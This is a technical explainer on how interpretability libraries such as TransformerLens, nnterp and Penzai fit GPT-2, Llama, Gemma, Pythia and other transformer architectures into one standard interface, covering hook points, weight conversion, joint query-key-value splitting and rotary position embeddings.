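# Fitting different transformer architectures into one standardized interface for interpretability

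## Why interpretability tools need a standard transformer

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Companies and research groups have published the weights of many such models, and researchers mostly run them with Transformers, a Python library that the company Hugging Face maintains. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find which parts of a network produce a given behavior, and by what steps. To do this, researchers need to read the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers of its computation, and to change them and see how the prediction changes.

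Published models differ slightly in architecture, and the code that runs them varies even more. An analysis script written for one model will often crash on another or, worse, run and give a wrong answer. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, maps every supported model onto a standard layout, called the canonical form, which fixes the names of components and activations and the shapes of weights. The canonical form is much like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so GPT-2 is a sensible place to start.

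### The GPT-2 block

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, so it processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The smallest version has 12 blocks, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. It represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, a width called d_model.

The model first looks up each token's vector in one table and its position's vector in another, then adds the two. The sum is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of the transformer around this vector. Each layer applies a linear map to the residual stream to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the initial embedding plus the outputs of all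 the layers so far.

A block makes two of these additions. Write x_pre for the residual stream as it enters the block, x_mid for its value halfway through and x_post for its value at the end:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x_{\text{pre}}))$$

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

The x_post of one block is the x_pre of the next. Attn is the attention layer, the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. MLP (for "multilayer perceptron") is the feed-forward layer, which treats each token separately. LN is layer normalization, which brings a vector to a standard scale before a layer uses it:

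$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's 768 entries, γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This step normalizes only the layer's input, not the residual stream.

The attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 consists of 12 heads that work in parallel, each with vectors of width d_head = 768/12 = 64. Let u_i be the normalized vector of token i, written as a row. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

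$$q_i = u_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = u_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = u_i W_V + b_V$$

The match between token i's query and token j's key determines how much of token j's value goes into the result for token i. The head first computes a score for every pair of tokens, then turns the scores in each row into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total so that they sum to one:

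$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \;\; (j \le i)$$

To keep later tokens out, the code in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* overwrites their scores with −10,000 before the softmax, which leaves them a weight of practically zero. The table of weights A is the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix carries the result back to width 768:

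$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{Attn}(u)_i = \sum_{\text{heads } h} z_i^h W_O^h + b_O$$

For the last step, most code instead lays the 12 z vectors end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, because a single large multiplication is faster. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting the large matrix into one piece per head, multiplying each head's z vector by its piece, and adding the results. Interpretability researchers prefer the sum because each term is the contribution of one head.

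The feed-forward layer is simpler. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers (d_mlp), applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each of them, and narrows the result again:

$$\text{MLP}(u) = \text{GELU}(u W_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

After the twelfth block, the model normalizes the residual stream one last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives 50,257 numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns them into probabilities.

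### Reading and replacing activations

Researchers might want to inspect most of the quantities in these formulas, but ordinary model code makes many of them hard to reach. In Hugging Face's GPT-2 file, a single variable called hidden_states holds x_pre, then x_mid, then x_post, each overwriting the one before. The attention scores are in a local variable, w, which the mask and the softmax overwrite a few lines later. PyTorch, the underlying framework, lets users attach a function (a "hook") to any module, which is a building block of the network with its own object. The hook receives the module's input or output, but it can't be attached to a local variable. Hugging Face's code can also return the attention patterns and the residual stream after each block on request, but only after the run is over, when it is too late to change anything.

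A hook point solves this simply. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes it as a module that returns its input unchanged, placed at a chosen spot in the forward pass under a fixed name. PyTorch can attach a function to it because it is a module. The hook point does nothing by itself, so the model's predictions stay the same until someone attaches a function.

Reading an activation takes two lines. This example fetches the attention patterns of all the heads in block 5 (counting from zero):

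```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in")
pattern = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

The result has four dimensions: the prompt's place in the batch, the head, the position of the query and the position of the key. To replace an activation, the researcher writes a function that receives the old value and returns a new one. Here the function sets the z vectors of head 7 to zero, which removes whatever that head would have moved between tokens:

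```python
def remove_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 7, :] = 0
    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Eiffel Tower is in",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", remove_head)])
```

If the probability of " Paris" drops sharply, head 7 mattered for that answer. A common variation, activation patching, replaces the activation with its value from a different prompt instead of with zero.

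This works only if each name refers to the right quantity, and it is easy to get that wrong. In version 3 of the library, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the hook point attn.hook_out twice, once as the attention layer's output and once as the residual stream after attention. By the first update formula, these differ by x_pre. The alias table in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* correctly assigns x_mid to ln2.hook_in, the input to the second normalization. A researcher who followed the first page and used attn.hook_out as the residual stream would get a tensor of the expected shape but with the wrong values.

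### Three ways in which models differ

The Transformers library supports more than 400 architectures and deliberately gives them no common internal layout. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes the library's "one model, one file" policy, under which a reader should find all of a model's logic in a single file, and model-specific behavior should stay there rather than move into shared abstractions. As a result, one short function for position encoding appears in more than 70 files. This arrangement suits people who want to understand or modify one model, but it is inconvenient for people who want to run the same experiment on ten.

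The same part often has different names in different models. The list of blocks is at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, Meta's family of open models. The table follows the two mappings in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, but omits the path to the block from names inside a block.

| Role | Canonical name | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | embed | transformer.wte | model.embed_tokens |
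| Position embedding | pos_embed | transformer.wpe | none |
| List of blocks | blocks | transformer.h | model.layers |
| Normalization before attention | ln1 | ln_1 | input_layernorm |
| Queries, keys, values | attn.q, attn.k, attn.v | attn.c_attn | self_attn.q_proj, k_proj, v_proj |
| Attention output | attn.o | attn.c_proj | self_attn.o_proj |
| Normalization before feed-forward | ln2 | ln_2 | post_attention_layernorm |
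| Feed-forward gate | mlp.gate | none | mlp.gate_proj |
| Feed-forward input | mlp.in | mlp.c_fc | mlp.up_proj |
| Feed-forward output | mlp.out | mlp.c_proj | mlp.down_proj |
| Final normalization | ln_final | transformer.ln_f | model.norm |
| Unembedding | unembed | lm_head | lm_head |

When only a module's name differs between models, a lookup table is enough. Differences in how a module packages its output belong in the same category, and they have caused real damage. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that from version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, returned a bare tensor instead of a tuple, which introduced silent bugs into many interpretability experiments. Code that takes the first element of the output runs without error in both cases, but it gets the residual stream for the whole batch of prompts from the tuple and for only the first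 prompt from the tensor.

**Weight storage.** GPT-2 keeps the query, key and value matrices of all its heads side by side in one matrix, c_attn, with 768 rows and 3 × 768 = 2,304 columns. Llama keeps three separate matrices. The arithmetic is the same either way, because multiplying by matrices that stand side by side gives their separate products side by side:

$$u\,[\,W_Q \mid W_K \mid W_V\,] = [\,uW_Q \mid uW_K \mid uW_V\,]$$

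No single object in GPT-2 corresponds to attn.q, so renaming is not enough. Someone also has to split the matrix at the right columns and reshape the pieces, which loses no information if done correctly.

Models can also store their weights differently even when they do the same computation. The GLM models have separate query, key and value matrices and the same type of feed-forward layer as Llama, but Hugging Face's code for them combines two feed-forward matrices that Llama stores separately. The kind of model therefore doesn't determine the storage format, so a library has to record both.

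**Computation.** Many models since GPT-2 use different formulas, and renaming or reshaping can't turn one formula into another. Two of these differences explain the "none" entries in the table. Llama has no table of position vectors because it uses rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the queries and keys. GPT-2 has no gate because it uses the plain feed-forward layer above, while Llama uses a gated MLP, which multiplies two intermediate vectors together. Llama also uses RMSNorm, which normalizes without subtracting the mean.

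Other variants change the attention layer further. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Softcapping squeezes the attention scores into a fixed range, sliding windows restrict attention to the most recent tokens, and attention sinks let a head put weight somewhere other than on real tokens. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward layer with many small ones and use only a few of them for each token. Some models normalize a layer's output as well as its input. In models with parallel blocks, the attention and feed-forward layers both start from x_pre, so there is no x_mid for a hook point to capture.

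The decision tree in TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide* covers these differences in five questions for people adding models: which normalization the model uses, which position encoding it uses, whether queries, keys and values come separately or combined, whether there is a gate, and whether there are fewer key-value heads than query heads. Only the third question concerns storage; the other four concern computation, which requires most of the work.

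### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

A library can give all these models a common interface in two ways. The first is to reimplement them as a single configurable transformer, with a setting for each variant, and load the published weights into it. TransformerLens did this for its first two major versions with a class called HookedTransformer. Because the library's developers write all the model code, they can put a hook point anywhere, including between the attention scores and the softmax. But they also have to write every new variant by hand, and a small mistake produces a model that doesn't quite match the published one. The second way is to leave the original Hugging Face code running and wrap it, so that the library supplies only the standard names and the hook points. TransformerBridge, the successor to HookedTransformer, works this way, as does Dumas's much smaller library nnterp.

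A reimplementation and a wrapper both need the table of names, and both have to split GPT-2's joint matrix so that researchers can study queries alone. A reimplementation must also reproduce the model's computation, while a wrapper can mostly leave that to the original code. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the project's maintainer, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the old design and says that support lagged behind the field as a result. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, while the first release with TransformerBridge covered 48 architectures. Coverage clearly grew, although the comparison is loose because families and architectures are not quite the same unit.

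A drawback of wrapping is that the tool depends on code that others maintain for other purposes. In Dumas's example, nnterp has to find an intermediate variable inside Hugging Face's attention function to access attention patterns, and a new release that merely renames the variable can break that access.

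## One configuration and one set of weight shapes

An object called HookedTransformerConfig holds HookedTransformer's settings and determines which formulas it uses. TransformerLens deprecated HookedTransformer in version 3.0, but TransformerBridge still converts weights and activations to the older class's shapes. HookedTransformer handles only decoder-only models like GPT-2. Older designs such as T5 and BERT, which don't generate text the same way, have their own classes.

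### Loading a model

The researcher writes one line:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
```

The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) then does the following, in this order:

1. It reads the model's Hugging Face configuration, a short list of dimensions and options that accompanies the published weights.
2. It translates this list into a HookedTransformerConfig.
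3. It loads the published weights and converts them to the canonical names and shapes.
4. It builds an empty standard transformer from the configuration.
5. It processes the weights and copies them into the model.

Translating the configuration mostly means renaming fields. GPT-2's configuration calls the width of the residual stream n_embd and the number of heads n_head, many newer models call them hidden_size and num_attention_heads, and TransformerLens calls them d_model and n_heads. Some values have to be calculated. GPT-2's configuration doesn't include d_head, so the library divides the width, 768, by the number of heads, 12. The developers of TransformerLens have to supply other values themselves. For example, GPT-2's configuration doesn't specify layer normalization, because Hugging Face's GPT-2 code has no alternative.

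Each architecture has a function that converts its weights, often only about 40 statements long. The one in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/qwen2.py* (2025) starts by simply renaming weights, copying `embed_tokens.weight` to `embed.W_E` and each block's `input_layernorm.weight` to `ln1.w`. The same function also converts Qwen1.5, because Hugging Face gives Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 the same architecture name.

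The canonical form has a bias for every query, key and value, but many newer models have none. The standard model's biases start at zero, so leaving them there gives the same output as having no biases.

In the last step, the library by default also rewrites the weights in ways that should not change the predictions, such as folding the normalization weights into the next layer. It then passes the tensors to PyTorch one at a time with strict checking off. In this mode, PyTorch skips a tensor whose name matches nothing in the model and raises an error only if the shape is wrong. So if a conversion function puts the wrong numbers into a tensor of the right shape, the model will still load without an error.

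### What the settings switch

The table groups the main settings in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026) by the part of the model they affect.

| Part | Main settings | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Position | positional_embedding_type, rotary_dim, rotary_base | Whether position enters through a learned table, rotary embeddings or a bias on the attention scores |
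| Attention | n_heads, d_head, n_key_value_heads, attn_scale, attn_types, window_size, attn_scores_soft_cap, use_qk_norm | The number and width of heads, whether they share keys and values, how far back they look, and how the model scales or limits their scores |
| Feed-forward | d_mlp, act_fn, gated_mlp, num_experts, experts_per_token | The hidden width, the nonlinear function, the gate, and the number of experts |
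| Normalization | normalization_type, eps, use_normalization_before_and_after, final_rms | The formula, and where in the model it applies |
| Output | d_vocab_out, output_logits_soft_cap | The number of logits and any limit on their size |

Apart from the dimensions, four settings account for most of the difference between GPT-2's configuration and Llama's: the position type changes from "standard" to "rotary", the normalization type changes from "LN" to "RMS", the activation function becomes "silu", and gated_mlp becomes true. Another setting, parallel_attn_mlp, changes how a block's attention and MLP layers connect, and is used for GPT-J.

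One setting controls whether TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-text token in front of every prompt. It does so by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads often attend to the first position when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them. Anyone comparing its output with Hugging Face's has to give both models the same tokens, or every position will be off by one.

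The list of settings has grown with the models, from 66 in November 2024, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* (2024), to 79 in April 2026. The later count includes settings inherited from a smaller configuration class that TransformerLens uses for TransformerBridge. Nine of the 13 additions concern rotary embeddings, mostly because model developers have found several ways to extend them to longer texts.

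Many settings exist for just one model family. The documentation lists both softcaps and the extra normalization after each layer as features that only Google's Gemma 2 uses. It links one of the methods for stretching rotary embeddings to OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Another setting, final_rms, replaces the last layer normalization with RMSNorm. It exists because of a bug in the code Nanda used to train some small models. Those models were trained with the bug, so the library has to reproduce it.

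Such notes go out of date. The attention code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) describes local attention, in which each token attends only to recent tokens, as a feature that only GPT-Neo uses. About a hundred lines later, the same code has a branch for Gemma 3's local layers.

Some differences between architectures have no setting. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 both normalize queries and keys before comparing them, but Gemma 3 normalizes each head separately, d_head numbers at a time, while OLMo 2 treats the queries of all heads as one long vector. The setting use_qk_norm covers only Gemma's version. The attention code handles OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE by checking whether original_architecture, which holds Hugging Face's name for the model class, is on a list of three names. The documentation describes this field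 as an aid to loading weights, but it also changes the forward pass, so two configurations that differ only in this field can give different outputs.

All this makes the code longer and harder to keep correct. The attention file grew from 236 statements in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/* (2024) to 341 in May 2026. Each new setting also has to be applied everywhere it matters, and the separate rotary base for Gemma 3's local layers is not. The rotary base is the constant that sets how fast the rotations slow down across a head's dimensions. The code that first builds the table of rotations uses the local base in those layers, but the function that extends the table for longer prompts uses the ordinary base in every layer. The May 2026 listing also shows that the project's automated tests did not reach the branches for OLMo, Gemma 3's local base or softcapping in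 that run.

### Weight shapes with a separate axis for heads

Whatever the published format, attention weights end up in these shapes, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/attention.py* (2026) also documents:

| Weight | Canonical shape | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | [n_heads, d_model, d_head] | [12, 768, 64] |
| W_O | [n_heads, d_head, d_model] | [12, 64, 768] |
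| b_Q, b_K, b_V | [n_heads, d_head] | [12, 64] |
| b_O | [d_model] | [768] |

Models with shared key and value heads need an extra rule for W_K and W_V, but W_Q and W_O keep these shapes.

Because the head comes first, W_Q[7] is simply the query matrix of head 7. Researchers often want to know what a head would write to the residual stream if it attended to a given token. They can multiply two slices to find out:

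```python
attn = model.blocks[5].attn
OV = attn.W_V[7] @ attn.W_O[7]   # [768, 64] @ [64, 768] -> [768, 768]
```

Elhage and colleagues call this product the OV circuit. A head's output depends only on the product and not on the two matrices separately.

The separate head axis is there for researchers, and the forward pass mostly removes it. By default, the code joins the 12 pieces of W_O back into one matrix and does a single multiplication, which matches Hugging Face's result exactly, according to a comment in the code. It computes each head's contribution separately only if the researcher turns on `use_attn_result`, because doing so requires storing 12 vectors of 768 numbers for every token instead of one.

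Conversion also has to match the orientation of the weight matrices. TransformerLens multiplies a row vector by a matrix on its right, so its matrices have one row per input and one column per output. PyTorch's usual linear layer stores the transpose. When the head widths add up to d_model, the query matrix is square before it is split into heads, so omitting the transpose still produces the expected shape.

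### Splitting a joint query-key-value matrix

In GPT-2's joint matrix, c_attn, the first 768 columns are for queries, the next 768 for keys and the last 768 for values. Within each third the heads follow one another, 64 columns each. Head 7 has its queries in columns 448 to 511 (counting from zero), its keys in columns 1,216 to 1,279 and its values in columns 1,984 to 2,047. Conversion takes three lines, shown here for the queries:

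```python
W = c_attn.weight                                # [768, 2304]
W_Q, W_K, W_V = W.split(768, dim=1)              # three of [768, 768]
W_Q = W_Q.reshape(768, 12, 64).permute(1, 0, 2)  # [12, 768, 64]
```

The same steps apply to the keys and values. The joint bias, a vector of 2,304 numbers, is split at the same places. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) shows that TransformerBridge also splits into equal thirds by default. TransformerBridge accepts a different splitting function for models with another layout.

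One such model is GPT-NeoX, the architecture of EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model and of its Pythia models, which interpretability researchers use a lot. Pythia-160M has the same width and heads as GPT-2 small, and its joint matrix contains the same kind of data in a different order. The queries, keys and values of head 0 come first, then those of head 1, and so on, with 3 × 64 = 192 numbers per head. Hugging Face stores the matrix with outputs as rows, so the conversion is:

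```python
W = query_key_value.weight         # [2304, 768]
W = W.reshape(12, 3, 64, 768)      # head, q/k/v, d_head, d_model
W_Q = W[:, 0].permute(0, 2, 1)     # [12, 768, 64]
```

Any tool with a fixed layout has to deal with this. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, uses GPT-2's order internally. *Add missing inference support for GPTNeoXForCausalLM (Pythia and GPT-NeoX base models)* (fairydreaming and Szymczyk, 2024) adds Pythia to it by reshaping the matrix in the same way and then joining all the queries, then all the keys, then all the values. It does the same for the bias, using code from the converter for BLOOM, another model with the per-head order.

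Suppose a converter transposes Pythia-160M's matrix and then splits it as if it came from GPT-2. Every tensor has the expected shape, so the model loads. But the first third of the columns, which should hold all the queries, actually holds everything belonging to heads 0 to 3. The first few heads come out like this:

| Head in the converted model | Its queries are really | Its keys are really | Its values are really |
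|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | queries of head 0 | queries of head 4 | queries of head 8 |
| 1 | keys of head 0 | keys of head 4 | keys of head 8 |
| 2 | values of head 0 | values of head 4 | values of head 8 |
| 3 | queries of head 1 | queries of head 5 | queries of head 9 |

Of the 36 blocks of 64 columns, only two land where they should: the queries of head 0 and the values of head 11.

Splitting the joint matrix's output in the wrong order can give a head the wrong result. For example, a GPT-NeoX model might have two heads of width 1 and a prompt of one token. The token can attend only to itself, so each head's attention weight is 1 and its result z is just its value. If the joint matrix produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, these are q, k, v for head 0 and then for head 1, so the correct results are 3 and 6. The GPT-2 order would treat the last two numbers as the values and give 5 and 6.

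With longer prompts the attention patterns are wrong too, but they still look like attention patterns because the softmax makes each row sum to one whatever the scores are. A researcher would have to check the model's predictions or compare its activations with the original model's to notice the mistake.

### Constants that conversion has to absorb

Some models multiply by or add a fixed number at a point where the canonical form has no such step. The converter can often build that number into a nearby weight, and Gemma has two examples of this.

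Gemma multiplies each token's embedding by the square root of d_model before the first block. In Gemma 2B, d_model is 2,048, so the factor is about 45.3. If E is the published embedding matrix, the canonical one is

$$W_E = \sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}\; E$$

Gemma also uses E to compute the logits, as NVIDIA notes in its documentation for converting the model. The factor doesn't apply to that step, so the converter has to make two copies of E and scale only the input copy. The two matrices therefore differ by a factor of 45.3 in TransformerLens, although they are identical in the published model.

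Forgetting the factor produces a misleading error. The first attention layer normalizes its input, which removes almost all of the difference in scale, so its attention patterns come out nearly right. The results go wrong when the layer adds its output to an embedding that is 45 times too small.

Gemma's other peculiarity is in its normalization. Ordinary RMSNorm multiplies the normalized vector by a learned weight w. Gemma multiplies by 1 + w, as Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm* documents:

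$$\text{RMSNorm}_{\text{Gemma}}(x) = (1 + w) \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \epsilon}}$$

The converter adds 1 to every stored weight so that the standard formula gives the right result. Without this, a stored weight of 0.2 would scale its entry by 0.2 instead of 1.2, making the entry six times too small. Here too, you can't tell the two kinds of weight apart by tensor shape, since both are vectors of length d_model. The conversion code for OLMo 3 includes a reminder that this model doesn't need the extra 1 (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py*, 2026).

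This trick works only for constants. Modular also notes that Gemma multiplies by the scale before rounding the result back to the model's lower precision, while ordinary RMSNorm multiplies after rounding. Changing w can't reproduce a different order of operations. The effect is only as large as the rounding error, but it can stop two implementations from agreeing exactly.

### Penzai's narrower configuration

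Penzai, a library from Google DeepMind for the JAX framework, also rebuilds published models from its own parts. Its configuration for Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which Penzai's *LlamalikeTransformerConfig* documents, has 20 settings, many of them familiar:

| Choice | TransformerLens | Penzai |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | d_model | embedding_dim |
| Query heads and key-value heads | n_heads, n_key_value_heads | num_kv_heads, query_head_multiplier |
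| Type of feed-forward layer | gated_mlp, act_fn | mlp_variant |
| Type of normalization | normalization_type | none: always RMSNorm |
| Normalization of a layer's output | use_normalization_before_and_after | use_post_attn_norm, use_post_ffw_norm |
| Limit on attention scores | attn_scores_soft_cap | attn_logits_soft_cap |
| Limit on output logits | output_logits_soft_cap | final_logit_softcap |
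| Parallel attention and feed-forward | parallel_attn_mlp | none |

The two lists overlap this much because the models determine most of their entries. For example, any library that rebuilds Gemma 2 needs two softcaps.

Penzai differs in that each configuration covers fewer architectures. GPT-NeoX, which has parallel blocks, ordinary layer normalization and biases throughout, gets a separate class with 13 settings, described in Penzai's *GPTNeoXTransformerConfig*. This keeps each list of settings short and rules out many combinations that no real model uses. Users also specify the number of key-value heads and a multiplier, so the query heads always divide evenly among the key-value heads. The drawback is that each new family needs more code, and coverage within a family can still be partial. Penzai's converter for GPT-NeoX handles only the most common options, according to Penzai's *gpt_neox_from_huggingface_model*,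 though these cover the 20-billion-parameter model and the Pythia models.

A short list of settings can also use one setting for separate features that happen to occur together in the models it was made for. Penzai has one switch, `tie_embedder_and_logits`, for both sharing the embedding matrix between input and output and scaling the embeddings by Gemma's square-root factor. (The documentation says the factor scales the embeddings down, but Gemma scales them up.) Llama 3.2 1B shares the matrix but does not scale the embeddings, so neither setting describes it exactly. A converter can work around this by turning the switch off and storing the same matrix twice.

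## Rotary position embeddings

Apart from hiding later tokens, attention gives the same score to a given query and key wherever their tokens are in the sequence, so a model has to add position information somewhere. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the residual stream once, before the first block. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu et al., 2021) proposed rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which leave the residual stream unchanged and instead rotate the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles proportional to the token's position.

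EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings* (2021) compared rotary position embeddings (RoPE) with learned positions in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. The validation loss was 2.173 with RoPE and 2.240 with learned positions. Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Pythia all use RoPE. They differ in which coordinates they rotate together, how many they rotate and how fast, but none of these choices changes the shape of a weight matrix.

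### Why the score depends only on distance

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats every pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position i, it turns the pair (a, b) by the angle iθ:

$$(a,\, b) \;\rightarrow\; (a\cos i\theta - b\sin i\theta,\;\; a\sin i\theta + b\cos i\theta)$$

Here θ is the pair's frequency, in radians per token. The rotation changes the pair's direction but not its length.

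The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that a query pair points in direction α and the matching key pair in direction β. After rotation they point in directions α + iθ and β + jθ, so this pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + (i - j)\theta\big)$$

to the dot product. The two positions appear only as the difference i − j. If both tokens move 100 places to the right, the score stays the same.

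Write R_i for the matrix that rotates all the pairs of a row vector at once, each at its own frequency. Rotating forward by i steps and back by j steps is the same as rotating by i − j steps, so the score for the whole head is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i R_i)\cdot(k_j R_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{q_i\, R_{i-j}\, k_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The frequencies follow a fixed formula and involve no learning. If d is the number of coordinates that rotate, then pair p has the frequency

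$$\theta_p = 10{,}000^{-2p/d}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2} - 1$$

The number 10,000 is the rotary base. In a head of width 64, the first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle about every 6.3 tokens, while the last pair takes about 47,000 tokens. The angles of the fast pairs therefore differ clearly between neighboring tokens, but those of the slow pairs hardly change within a paragraph.

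RoPE doesn't guarantee that the connection between tokens weakens as they get farther apart, although Su and colleagues argued that it does weaken. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) proves that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance. The paper also identifies heads in Google's Gemma 7B that use the fast pairs to attend to the previous token, whatever it is.

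### Two ways to pair the coordinates

The formula doesn't specify which coordinates form a pair. GPT-J (2021) pairs neighbors, so coordinate 0 goes with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. GPT-NeoX pairs the first half of the vector with the second half, so in a head of width 64 with full rotation, coordinate 0 goes with 32 and 1 with 33. EleutherAI published code for both versions on the same page. Papers still describe RoPE either way. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) pairs neighbors, while *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs halves.

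The vector (1, 2, 3, 4) at position 1 illustrates the difference. Its four coordinates form two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 10,000^(−1/2) = 0.01, so the first pair turns by 1 radian and the second by 0.01 radians.

| | Pair turned by 1 radian | Pair turned by 0.01 radian | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors (GPT-J) | (1, 2) → (−1.143, 1.922) | (3, 4) → (2.960, 4.030) | (−1.143, 1.922, 2.960, 4.030) |
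| Halves (GPT-NeoX) | (1, 3) → (−1.984, 2.462) | (2, 4) → (1.960, 4.020) | (−1.984, 1.960, 2.462, 4.020) |

The two conventions are equally expressive, because reordering the coordinates turns one into the other. Moving the even-numbered coordinates (counting from zero) ahead of the odd-numbered ones turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (1, 3, 2, 4). Pairing the first half with the second then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, as GPT-J does. The result is (−1.143, 2.960, 1.922, 4.030), which has the same numbers as the GPT-J row in the new order.

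A converter can build this reordering into the weights, since each coordinate of a query or key comes from one column of W_Q or W_K. For a model that rotates the full width of each head:

```python
order = [*range(0, d_head, 2), *range(1, d_head, 2)]
W_Q, b_Q = W_Q[:, :, order], b_Q[:, order]
W_K, b_K = W_K[:, :, order], b_K[:, order]
```

Reordering the entries of a query and a key in the same way doesn't change their dot product, so the attention pattern stays the same. The values don't need reordering because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

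HookedTransformer leaves the weights in their published order and selects the pairing with a setting, `rotary_adjacent_pairs`. In the configuration that TransformerLens documents, this setting defaults to false, which pairs each dimension in the first half of the rotated dimensions with the corresponding one in the second half. An outdated comment in the attention code describes GPT-J's adjacent pairing as the default.

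With the wrong pairing, the model still loads and runs. The rotated vectors have the right shape and even the right length. The scores still depend only on distance, too, but in the wrong way. If the query and the key are both (1, 2, 3, 4) before rotation, their dot products are:

| Distance between the tokens | Neighbors | Halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

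The mistake makes the attention scores between tokens at different positions wrong but leaves each token's score with itself correct, so a test on a one-token prompt can't detect it.

### Rotating only part of each head

Some models rotate only the first part of each query and key. GPT-J rotates 64 of its 256 coordinates per head, and Pythia-160M rotates 16 of 64. CodeGen, a family of models for writing code, also rotates only part of each head and pairs neighboring coordinates as GPT-J does, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/codegen_attention.py*.

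The score then has two parts, one that depends on distance and one that doesn't:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\text{rot}}\, R_{i-j}\, (k_j^{\text{rot}})^{\top} + q_i^{\text{rest}} \cdot k_j^{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The setting rotary_dim gives the number of rotated coordinates. If a converter leaves it out, HookedTransformer sets it to d_head and rotates every coordinate. For Pythia-160M, this would rotate 48 coordinates that should not be rotated. It would also rotate the first 16 incorrectly, because coordinate 0 would pair with coordinate 32 instead of 8, and the frequency formula would use d = 64 instead of 16.

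A model may not need to rotate all its coordinates. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters without rotating the slowest-rotating pairs of coordinates, and performance improved. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied models that were already trained. They found a band of dimensions with unusually large values in several models, and switching off the rotation below that band had little effect on performance.

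### Slower rotations for longer texts

A model trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens often does badly on longer ones, partly because of RoPE. A fast pair goes around the circle many times in 8,192 tokens, so training covers every angle. A slow pair may cover only part of the circle, and a longer text then rotates it to angles absent from training. Dividing every frequency by the same factor would avoid this, but it would also reduce how far the fast pairs rotate between nearby tokens, and the model needs that rotation to tell those tokens apart.

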